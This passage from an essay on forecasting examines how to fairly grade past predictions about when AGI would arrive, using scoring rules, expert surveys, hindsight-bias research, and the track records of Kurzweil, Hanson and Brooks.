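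So a grader can think that AGI has almost certainly not arrived and still expect the 35-year forecaster to score better. But the 11% has to be uncertainty about the facts, as when a grader is 11% confident that AI has reached DeepMind's "competent" level. A grader who knows that AI meets Turing's definition and gives that definition 11% weight hasn't chosen a definition, and would do better to score both forecasts separately under each definition.

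### What the constant chance hides

The two forecasters' medians determine their chances for 2026 only because both assumed a constant yearly chance. Another forecaster might also have a median of 35 years but think of AGI as a long construction project, and so spread the probability in a bell curve around 2049 with a standard deviation of ten years. That gives AGI only a 1.1% chance of arriving by 2026. If it has arrived by then, the evidence favours the 200-year forecaster over this one by 3.8 to 1, even though the 200-year forecaster's median was much later.

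The opposite can happen with a long forecast. The logarithmic spread used earlier to test Brooks's view has a median of about 316 years but gives AGI a 16% chance of arriving within thirty. A constant yearly chance with the same median would make that about 6%. A forecast of "probably centuries" could therefore get quite different marks, and a grader who converts it to a constant yearly chance is adding an assumption the skeptic didn't state.

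AI researchers have put less probability on very early and very late dates than the constant-chance curve implies. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Respondents who named a number of years for each probability gave medians of 5 years for a 10% chance that machines could do every task, 20 years for a 50% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance. A constant yearly chance with the same 20-year median would reach 10% after 3 years and 90% after 66.

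Their answers also depended on how the question was asked. The other half of the respondents were given fixed numbers of years and asked for probabilities. Their median answers were 10% within ten years and 50% within forty, so the wait for a 50% chance was twice as long as in the first half's answers. For machines able to do every occupation, the median probability within ten years was zero. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity, so a grader has to decide whether people who write "0%" mean it literally.

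A more serious flaw in the constant-chance model is that the expected wait never changes. After twelve years without AGI, the 200-year forecaster still expects to wait another 200 years and the 35-year forecaster another 35, whatever AI has learned to do in the meantime. Hardly anyone in the real dispute reasons like that, since skeptics and AI-risk proponents both point to what AI can already do.

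### Signs short of arrival

A grader can score a sign of progress in the same way as the arrival of AGI, if they know how likely each forecaster thought it was. Suppose that in 2014 the 35-year forecaster gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one of the famous Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2026, and the 200-year forecaster gave 2%. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem then favours the 35-year forecaster by 5 to 1, almost as strongly as AGI would. But a skeptic who thought mathematics would be much easier for machines than common sense might also have said 10%, and the solution would then favour neither that skeptic nor the 35-year forecaster.

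The solution did surprise most experts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that the median respondent in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers expected AI to solve a problem of that kind around 2054. That is strong evidence that researchers underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, but weaker evidence that AGI is near, because AI's abilities are uneven.

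Some skeptics reportedly named such signs long ago. In September 2026, Aaronson (2026) recalled in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that about twenty years earlier, he and many other computer scientists used to say AI would not take over the world without warning. They expected people to first see AI agents break out of containment, hack websites together and solve Millennium problems. Aaronson thinks these signs have now appeared, and has no patience with people who keep replacing each sign with a harder one. But he was writing from memory, after the events, and AI has not come close to the sign he published in 2008, the one-second proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

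Forecasts with many dated milestones are easier to mark early. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numerical predictions with actual events and calculated a pace for each, where 100% meant that progress matched the scenario and 50% that it was half as fast. The overall pace was about 65%, which they raised to about 75% in July. The result also depended on the averaging rule. With the February data, averaging individual predictions instead of categories gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

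Nobody can calculate whether a forecast of "centuries" is on pace, because the skeptics gave almost no intermediate milestones. Brooks's lizard is an exception, but it has no test for whether it has been reached. A scenario full of dates can therefore look bad within a year, while a vague forecast of the same quality can't be marked at all.

### Robin Hanson's estimate of 200 to 400 years

One long forecast from this period came with a calculation that people can check. Robin Hanson, an economist who had once worked in AI, returned to a conference on uncertainty in AI in 2012. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that AI had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level abilities in the previous twenty years, at least in the areas he knew best, which involved probability. He saw no noticeable acceleration, and thought progress had slowed somewhat over thirty years because Judea Pearl's 1988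 book had been such a big advance. He asked a few others at the conference who had been in the field for twenty years, and they roughly agreed.

If covering 10% of the distance to human-level AI takes 20 years, the whole distance takes 200 years, or 400 if only 5% is covered in that time. Subtracting the 20 years already spent leaves 180 to 380. Hanson concluded that, "at current rates of progress", human-level AI was probably more than a hundred years away and might be many hundreds.

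Hanson kept asking experts until 2017. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), a page updated as the answers came in, lists them by subfield. Melanie Mitchell put analogical reasoning at 5%, Murray Shanahan put knowledge representation at 10%, and Claire Cardie put language at 20%. Aaron Dollar gave robotic grasping less than 1%, and Thore Husfeldt gave less than 0.5% for explanations that people can understand. But Boi Faltings thought that constraint satisfaction (finding values that obey a set of rules) had passed human level twenty years earlier.

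These answers let readers mark the method before 2200, one subfield at a time. Cardie's 20% in twenty years is one percentage point a year, so a straight line from 2013 puts language about a third of the way to human level in 2026. Henry Kautz's 2016 answer of 10% puts it at 15%. Both figures are far too low for models that can translate, hold a conversation and answer questions about a long document. Dollar's straight line has done much better, since human-level skill with the hands is still a long way off. The method failed worst in a subfield where companies could train on huge amounts of text, though Kautz had noticed that progress there was speeding up.

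### Where the straight line breaks

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* ("HLAI" is human-level AI) applied the same arithmetic to Hanson's survey and to a larger one from 2016. For each respondent, it divided the years worked in a subfield by the fraction of the distance covered, then subtracted the years already worked and the years between the survey and 2020. An answer of 5% in twenty years, given in 2012, gives 400 − 20 − 8 = 372 years from 2020, which is also the median for Hanson's group.

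| Respondents | Number | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey, 2012–2017 | About 15 | 372 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the subfield | 8 | 142 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the subfield | 38 | 86 years |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the subfield | 69 | 24 years |

The estimate of 36 years exactly matches the same survey's median answer to a direct question about when the chance would reach 50%. But other ways of asking about the date gave less consistent answers, so the match may be luck.

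Experience seems to explain much of the difference between 372 and 36 years, although the 142-year figure comes from only eight people. AI Impacts suggests that progress may have sped up, so that a twenty-year average includes a slow early period newcomers never saw, or that newcomers may exaggerate the progress they have seen. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents thought progress in their subfield was accelerating, as did four of the nine people who answered that question for Hanson.

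Even steady acceleration can make a straight-line forecast badly wrong. Suppose a field has covered 5% of the distance after twenty years, and the distance covered doubles every four years. Reaching 100% takes a little over four more doublings, or about 17 years, while a straight-line forecast gives 380 years.

Extending the trend in a straight line for another 372 years also assumes that the computing power available to researchers keeps growing at the same rate. If it grew a thousandfold in the twenty years that produced the 5%, it would have to grow by a further factor of about 10⁵⁶, which is physically impossible. Hanson's defenders can answer that each thousandfold increase may produce only another 5%, in which case AGI is even further off than 372 years once the growth stops. They can also say that a lack of ideas, rather than computing power, holds the field back. Both replies were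 easier to believe in 2012, before researchers got such a wide range of abilities from training similar networks on much more data and computing power.

AI Impacts also had to assume that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. A few important subfields might be enough for human-level AI, or the important ones might not have existed yet. In the 2016 survey, answers from people who named machine learning as a whole implied a wait of 32 years, compared with 44 years for those who named a narrow subfield. The wait for machine learning as a whole should be at least as long, because it includes the narrow subfields.

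The percentage is hard to interpret because nobody knows the full distance. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* points out that people discover more of the problem as AI solves parts of it, so the goal moves away almost as fast as AI approaches it. An expert in 2012 might have put language at 10% without knowing how far from human level a machine that could write an essay would still be. Underestimating the distance makes AGI look closer than it is, while overlooking acceleration makes it look further away, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

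Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* contrasts Hanson's kind of extrapolation with reasoning from first principles, which considers factors such as how much computation the brain uses and how much training data exists for each task. Reasoning from first principles could have allowed for growing resources, but it needs its own assumptions about how AI will turn them into ability.

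Hanson tied his estimate to the rate of progress at the time, and that rate didn't last. AGI could arrive next year without refuting an estimate made "at current rates". But Hanson used the calculation to tell people how long they would probably wait, and that forecast depended entirely on a steady rate, so it has already done badly.

### Forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts, the general public and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records at predicting world events. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an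 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century, which the forecast puts at 80%. Given that condition, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 50%, so the overall chance is about 80% × 50%, or 40%, though the date is easy to misread as an even chance. The same rough arithmetic gives 20% by 2039, 50% in the late 2050s and 60% by 2065.

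The question is also about what the panelists will agree on, which isn't quite the same as whether AGI exists. A panelist might expect AGI in 2045 but think the others will deny it until 2050. Commenters had criticised how the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (LEAP is the panel) presented an earlier question of this type, and the institute revised its report.

Experts disagree widely, which a single median doesn't show. Adamczewski combined the 2023 survey's answers about tasks and occupations, and found that the median researcher gave full automation a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. But a quarter of the researchers put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers unusually optimistic about their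 field.

Some individual forecasts have moved sharply since the panel answered. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

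Patel starts with mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit sums in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, although it has shown little sign of asking deep new questions or founding new fields. Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research, because companies mostly want to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models better, and they can find out by trying it. He also cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. His argument is weakest when it moves from research that companies can test quickly to expertise in every field. Patel himself recalls in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he had argued for a year and a half that models' poor ability to learn on the job limits their usefulness.

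Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion published two weeks later, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He doubts that better AI software, running on a fixed supply of computers, can keep speeding up research enough to compress a decade of progress into months.

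Under the scoring rule, what happens by the end of 2028 will be only weak evidence for one forecaster over the other. If Kokotajlo puts the chance of an explosion by then at 50%, an explosion would favour him by 2.5 to 1, and the lack of one would favour Erdil by 1.6 to 1. Erdil's predictions for 2027 can be checked sooner. He expects robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed and AI that can beat any game on Steam, a large online video game store.

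### Whether a changed forecast is evidence

News stories have treated the changes of mind as news about AGI. Croxton (2026) put one expert's admission, *‘I was seriously wrong’*, in the headline, next to the claim that superintelligence could arrive the following year. People who haven't changed their minds rarely make headlines, so a collection of such stories exaggerates how far opinion has moved.

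Surveying the same people twice avoids this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how much AI would change society by 2040, on a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters stayed within one level of their earlier answer. The changes were modest, but the second survey came before most of the year's mathematical results and before METR's study of Anthropic.

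When someone changes a forecast, the evidence is their reason for changing it, and a grader who counts both the change and the reason counts the same thing twice. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts for an AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers to 2027, and called METR's study the biggest single reason. They calculated from it that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this at less than 4%. Patel also cites METR's study, so the agreement between the two forecasts is much weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. If METR was wrong, both forecasts lose some of their support.

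A changed forecast is more informative when the forecaster has seen something that others can't. METR's staff saw the evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can learn something from their opinions that isn't in the public report. Patel and the AI Futures Project mostly worked from published material, which a grader can read directly.

If a group's forecasts keep moving earlier, it has probably been reacting too slowly. A forecaster who expects to raise a probability from 20% to 40% next year should say 40% now, so good forecasts shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks many of November's changes were overdue because the companies had already described their speed-up. On that view, the changes were more a correction of past mistakes than a response to anything that happened in November.

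The assessment also depends on whether a grader tracks the predicted date or the predicted wait. A forecaster who assumed the same chance of AGI every year, with a median wait of 35 years, would have named 2049 in 2014 and 2061 in 2026. The typical expert date has instead stayed near 2050, so the expected wait has shrunk by about a decade. This comparison is rough because the 2026 panel used a different definition and its 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century.

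Current forecasts can still help to give the two imaginary forecasters a provisional mark. For now, a grader who is certain that AGI hasn't arrived must put the 200-year forecaster slightly ahead. If AGI arrives in 2050, the evidence will favour the 35-year forecaster by about 3.2 to 1. The 200-year forecaster will win only if AGI arrives after about 2120, or never. The median expert on the 2026 panel gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and so should expect the 35-year forecaster to win in the end. Only someone who thinks AGI probably won't arrive in the next 94 years should expect the opposite.

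## How hindsight and the choice of grader change the mark

Anyone can score the two imaginary forecasters with a formula because they stated their probabilities, but Brooks, Ng and the others stated none. People who now call them foolish are also judging that a sensible person in 2014 would have known better. A grader who already knows what came next has to reconstruct what a sensible person would have thought then, and psychologists have been studying for fifty years how badly people do this.

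### Experiments on knowing the outcome

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments with Israeli university students. In the first, students read a 150-word account of an obscure event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. One group read nothing more. Four other groups each read an extra sentence reporting a different outcome as the real one, so three of the four reports were false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been.

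In one run of the experiment, students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, students who had read about the reported outcome rated it more likely than those who hadn't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The other two experiments come closer to what a grader does. Fischhoff told new students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without it, and the difference was still 9.2 points. When he asked students who knew the outcome to guess the answers of students who didn't, the difference was 8.7 points.

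Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The account included the statement that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, students told of a British victory rated its relevance at 5.8, compared with 4.3 for those told no outcome and 4.1 for those told that the Gurkas won. A grader who reviews the evidence from 2014 will probably be affected in a similar way. Neural networks' success with images now looks like an obvious sign, and the failure of Cyc looks irrelevant, though a careful person at the time would have weighed both.

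Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested people's memory of their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the chances of 15 possible events on each trip, such as a meeting with Mao. The researchers later asked them, without warning, to recall those estimates. For events they believed had happened, about three quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher chances than they really had (67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months). For events they thought hadn't happened, only 57% tended to remember giving lower chances than they had. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, which discusses the study, remarks that intelligence analysts also rarely seem very surprised by events.

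Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, distinguish three forms of the bias: people misremember what they predicted, see the outcome as inevitable, or believe they could have foreseen it. Misremembering mainly affects skeptics who recall their own old views. A grader who made no forecast in 2014 is more likely to think language models had to happen, or that anyone paying attention could have seen them coming. The three forms don't always occur together. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, a 2021 study, people's memories of their expectations shifted toward the outcome, but they rated that outcome as less inevitable and less foreseeable than they had beforehand.

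Hindsight bias is moderate on average. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found a mean effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, reviewed 122 studies and called the effect small, but their correlation of 0.17 converts to roughly 0.35 standard deviations, which is close to the later estimate. Guilbault and colleagues also found a weaker effect for real events than for general-knowledge questions, so hindsight may distort the grading of AI forecasts less than the average suggests.

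Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replications, lists a success in 2021 with 890 participants and failures in 2024 and 2025. The two reviews cover far more studies, so hindsight bias is very probably real, but a particular grader may not have it.

Even a moderate hindsight bias can matter when grading a forecast that gave an event a low probability. Suppose a well-informed person in 2014 would have given today's AI a 10% chance of existing by 2026. In Fischhoff's first experiment, telling students an outcome multiplied the odds they gave it by about 2 on average and 3.5 at most. The same multipliers would raise the 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to about 18% and 28%. A skeptic who said 5% was five points too low, but would look about 13 points too low to a typical biased grader and 23 to an extreme one. Students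 reading about a forgotten war are a poor model of people who have lived through twelve years of AI news, so these numbers only illustrate how the bias works.

Some of what looks like hindsight bias is ordinary learning. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. After two red and two blue draws, the chance of blue on the next draw is 50%. If the fifth ball is blue, a sensible person raises the estimate, to about 57% if every mix seemed equally likely at the start. People who watched neural networks improve with more data and computing power likewise learned that AI was easier to build than many had thought. Roese and Vohs explain that this knowledge should inform plans made now, but not judgments of people who could not have had it.

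### "Almost right" and "off on timing"

Forecasters who miss also reinterpret the record, usually in ways that help them. In *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (1998) found that experts readily accepted stories in which history had nearly gone differently when those stories protected a failed political forecast by suggesting that the predicted outcome had almost occurred. He called this the "I was almost right" defense. Experts use the opposite defense, "I was not almost wrong", to dismiss the suggestion that a successful view had nearly failed. According to CXO Advisory, an investment research firm that summarises Tetlock's 2005 book on expert judgment, experts also plead bad luck or say they were merely "off on timing". Those who relied heavily on such defenses hardly changed their confidence after a miss.

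Both sides of the AGI dispute can use these excuses. A skeptic could say that AGI would have taken centuries if a few researchers had not discovered the transformer in 2017, and that nobody can predict a lucky invention. An AI-risk proponent whose predicted date passes without AGI can say that it is still coming.

Such excuses are sometimes true. Fischhoff warned against blaming people for the occasional surprise when information is limited. But a forecaster who knew that one invention could ruin the forecast should have allowed for it at the time, by widening the range of dates or saying so. Aaronson did that in his late addition about "black swans". Brooks also mentions luck in his remark about the lizard, but only to say that he expected little from it.

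Being wrong only about timing is also a much weaker excuse when the forecast was mostly about timing. If AGI arrives in 2035, someone who said "centuries" and someone who said "2029" will both have been right that it was possible, but they disagreed mainly about when it would arrive.

### Kurzweil's predictions and five marks for them

Kurzweil's predictions are an unusually good test of graders because he published a long list of them with dates. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described the world of 2009. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the report on AI predictions that Brooks cited, had volunteers mark the predictions in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013).

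Armstrong split the text into 172 statements. Nine volunteers marked them on a five-point scale from true to false, each working through a different random order, and made 531 assessments in all. A second group, recruited through the website Youtopia, could choose which statements to mark. Before either group began, Armstrong marked ten random statements himself.

| Grader | Statements | Share marked right or mostly right |
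|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, in one count | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, in another count | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong alone | 10 | 50% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 | 30% |

The numbers in the middle column differ partly because people disagreed about what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the part about intelligent roads false and the part about local roads true, then wondered in a comment on the results whether they should have been two predictions. Kurzweil gets one out of two if they are counted separately, but probably a miss if they are counted together, since anyone could have predicted that local roads would stay mostly conventional.

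Other commenters blamed vague wording, which friendly and unfriendly readers interpret differently. Some suspected that the volunteers didn't know how far technology had already spread, or that Kurzweil thought it had spread further than it had. One commenter defended Kurzweil with Tetlock's timing defense, saying it was unfair to fail a forecast about cheap solar power for coming true two or three years late, though Armstrong had given every prediction two extra years.

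In 2020, 34 volunteers made 3,078 assessments of 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019. More than half of the assessments were "false". The volunteers included Daniel Kokotajlo and Zvi Mowshowitz, who both write about AI forecasts. On the five-point scale, the average standard deviation among the graders of a statement was 0.97. It would be zero if they all agreed, and 2 if half said "true" and half "false". They agreed perfectly on only five statements, all marked false and mostly about virtual reality and three-dimensional phone calls. They disagreed most about whether computation was so widespread that a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue".

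The year used for grading also affected the mark. Kurzweil had predicted that most teaching and most meetings would be remote. A commenter pointed out that both predictions were false in 2019 but true in 2020, because of a pandemic that had nothing to do with his reasons for making them.

Reviews of other futurists disagree too. In June 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine*. Three months later the programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher conclusion. They mostly graded different people. Karnofsky looked at science fiction writers such as Isaac Asimov, while Luu looked at well-known futurists including Kurzweil, so part of their disagreement is about who counts as a futurist.

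Graders who disagree this much about predictions about phones and roads will disagree at least as much about "human-level AI". If Kurzweil's score can range from 30% to 94%, one person's verdict on the skeptics deserves little trust, especially when that person has taken a side.

### The 2016 survey, marked in 2023 and again now

A 2016 survey asked 352 AI researchers to predict when AI would reach 32 milestones. The writer Scott Alexander graded their predictions in June 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and concluded that they had got the pace of progress "just right". The researchers gave even odds that AI would write a high school history essay by 2023, and in his judgment it did so that year. He counted six milestones that had come earlier than the median prediction and six that were late.

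That count depends on how strict the grader is. Alexander's own table gives six and six only if a miss of up to a year counts as on time. Without that allowance, at least eight milestones were late.

In 2022 the same survey team asked the questions again, mostly of different researchers, and the new predictions were much less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than predicted and none came late. The respondents expected that AI would not play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, although Alexander's judges all agreed that it had done so in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and reached five of the milestones, which the respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

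Alexander suspects that the researchers of 2016 were lucky. People may tend to say that a hard but possible task is about six years away, whenever they are asked. If AI then manages the task in 2023, that answer looks accurate if it was given in 2016 and much too late if it was given in 2022. His numbers partly fit this explanation. Over the six years between the surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later, about halfway between no change, as expected if people keep to a date, and six years, as expected if they always name the same wait.

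Hindsight also makes a flaw in the favourable mark of 2023 easier to see. Before 2066, a prediction for that year can be proved too late, if AI gets there first, but not too early. In 2016 the median respondent thought AI would prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals by 2066. AI has now proved the Riemann hypothesis, so this prediction was about forty years too late. The 2022 answer, 2037, was at least eleven years too late. The 2016 respondents also expected robots to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, and Erdil's forecast that robots will fold it at roughly human speed in 2027 suggests that they still don't. The same group was far too pessimistic about mathematics and too optimistic about laundry, so the average of those errors is a poor measure of whether it understood AI.

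Alexander also found that the 2022 respondents were poor at predicting which tasks would come first. The correlation between the predicted and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2. This is a reason for caution about relying on an expert's sense of which problems are hard, as Brooks did.

### Brooks as his own grader

Brooks marks his own predictions in public every year, which few forecasters do. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them annually until 2050. In the latest review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that they have "held up pretty well", though overall he was "a little too optimistic". He has not changed the original wording or dates, so readers can check his marks.

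Most of these predictions take the form "no earlier than", which is easy to get right. A prediction that something will happen no earlier than 2028 fails only if it happens before then, and it gets the same mark whether the thing arrives in 2029 or 2090. For instance, Brooks predicted that robots able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would arrive no earlier than 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he counted this as correct in mid-2026, eighteen months early, because nobody had shown a robot that could reliably do even one of the tasks. He also marked six others before their dates. These marks look sound, but he earned them by setting lower limits, and we learn little from them about when he thought the robots would come.

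In 2025 Brooks also added a category called "hemming and hawing", for events that seem to have happened earlier than he predicted but, in his view, haven't really happened. He puts Waymo's taxis in it. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. Waymo appears to offer one, so most graders would probably call the prediction too pessimistic. Brooks replies that in 2018 everyone took "driverless" to mean that the cars drive themselves, whereas remote staff sometimes tell Waymo's cars what to do. When many traffic lights failed in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars sent so many requests for confirmation that they held up traffic.

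He has a point, because the companies did promise more than they delivered. But he has since let Waymo-style services count in grading another prediction, that fifty large cities would not have such taxis before 2028. This makes that prediction easier to refute, though he still expects it to hold. If he applied the same looser standard to the 2032 prediction, that prediction would be a clear miss.

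In 2018 he also predicted that the "next big thing" in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that someone had already published papers on it. He now counts this as correct because ChatGPT took off in 2023 and the transformer paper dates from 2017, though he acknowledges that he had no idea it would be language models. He would get less credit under the rule Armstrong gave his volunteers, which was that a prediction has to be something a reader could have used to make a profit at the time. It would have been hard to profit from knowing that some unnamed technology would be important in five to nine years. Language models are also a form of deep learning, whereas he had predicted something that would come after it.

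The scorecards don't cover Brooks's 2014 essay. The nearest entries from 2018 put an AI system with a mouse's kind of "ongoing existence" no earlier than 2030, and a robot that seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048. Mouse-like AI in 2031 would be consistent with that list, but in the 2014 essay Brooks thought even lizard-like AI by 2044 would take spectacular luck. He was describing different abilities, so he may not have changed his mind. Still, anyone who defends the 2014 essay by citing his good record since 2018 is relying on a more cautious set of claims.

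### What researchers remember believing

Several researchers now describe their old forecasts from memory, and we can compare some of these accounts with what they said at the time. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told The New York Times in 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even longer. In 2015 he had told The New Yorker that it would come no sooner than 2070, at least 55 years away. The forecast he remembers is close to the one he gave, though slightly shorter.

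AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio told a US Senate committee in 2023 that researchers had previously thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. In early 2015 he had told Popular Science that researchers were far from building even a machine as intelligent as a mouse. That remark fits his later summary, but it didn't include an estimate of when human-level AI would arrive, so it can't confirm that researchers thought it might be centuries away.

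Aaronson is partly right to remember his uncertainty as being "in the exponent". His 2008 comments left room for an early breakthrough, but in the sentence most people read, he wrote of centuries or millennia. His recollection makes his old view sound more open than that sentence did.

None of the three claims to have known all along, so their accounts are not simple cases of hindsight bias. People who publicly change their minds may even be tempted to exaggerate how distant their old forecast was, because that makes the change sound more dramatic. A statement from 2014 is better evidence of what someone believed then than anything they say twelve years later, however honest they are.

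### Was a long horizon reasonable in 2014?

In 2014, there was quite a lot of evidence that AGI was far away. AI researchers had been making failed predictions for decades, and Armstrong and Sotala had just shown that the experts' dates were no better than other people's. Programs could not pass a science test for fourth-graders. Hanson's contacts were reporting slow progress in their subfields. In January 2013, Armstrong's volunteers had given poor marks to Kurzweil, the best-known optimist, which was a fair reason to discount his date of 2029 for human-level AI. GPT-2, one of the first language models to attract wide attention, was still five years away.

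Some evidence also pointed to a shorter wait. Neural networks had suddenly become much better at recognising speech and images, and the typical expert in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040. Anyone who said "most likely, centuries" should have had a reason for disagreeing with that survey.

However, expert opinion was less settled than the 2040 date suggests. In the 2016 survey, the median answer was 2061 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for automating every occupation. The second date was 122 years away, so a skeptic who said in 2014 that full automation was more than a century away was close to the typical researcher's view on that question two years later. It seems unfair to call such a skeptic a crank.

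A long central estimate was defensible, but critics of the skeptics say that what people knew in 2014 didn't justify the confidence of a flat "centuries". We can test whether this criticism relies on hindsight by imagining that AI progress had stalled in 2015 and never resumed. If the criticism would still be fair, it doesn't depend on how things turned out.

Sotala's criticism of Brooks holds up without hindsight, because calling every date a guess while ruling out the next thirty years would be just as inconsistent if AI had made no progress. Sotala also wrote it in November 2014, too early to be influenced by language models. MIRI's January 2015 reply and Yudkowsky's 2008 complaint that Aaronson was treating ignorance as knowledge hold up for the same reason.

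Other criticisms fail the test because they rely on hindsight. Many people now mock Ng's comparison with Mars, but it would probably seem sensible, or at least harmless, if AI had stalled. The objection that Allen and Greaves overlooked what one kind of training could achieve also depends almost entirely on later events, since nobody in 2011 had seen a language model learn a wide range of skills. But AI Impacts' complaint that Allen and Greaves never measured the speed or the distance would hold whether or not AI had stalled.

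A defender of the skeptics can object that hindsight also affects, less obviously, which critics we quote. In 2014 people raised many objections to many forecasts, and we now remember Sotala and MIRI because AI went on to advance quickly. Had it stalled, we might be quoting whoever warned that the AI-risk proponents were wasting talented people's time. This is a fair reason not to credit the critics with special foresight, but it doesn't affect their argument, which was about what follows from not knowing.

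The defender can also appeal to experience. Brooks had worked in AI and robotics for nearly forty years, which perhaps entitled him to more confidence than the published evidence alone would support. That depends on whether experience helps people predict AI. The correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 in the 2022 survey suggests that it helps very little. Brooks could not have known this in 2014, but he did know of Armstrong and Sotala's finding about experts, because he quoted it in the same essay.

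I would therefore separate the estimate from the confidence, and mark the skeptics more harshly on the second. 

### How to mark the skeptics more fairly

Armstrong's instructions to the volunteers are a good model for limiting these problems. He fixed the deadline and the country in advance. He told graders to interpret words such as "routinely" as a reader in 1999 would have, and not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt. His example was the prophecy that "two mighty towers will fall", which seems to refer to the attacks of 11 September 2001 only once we know about them. He also told graders to ignore how obvious a prediction looked, because hindsight changes that.

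Before marking the skeptics' forecasts, a grader should write down one definition of AGI, one reading of each statement and one rule for forecasts that are still open. The grader should also give separate marks for whether a forecast came true and whether it was reasonable. Knowing what AI can do in 2026 is necessary for judging whether a forecast came true, but it could bias the grader's view of whether the forecast was reasonable when it was made.

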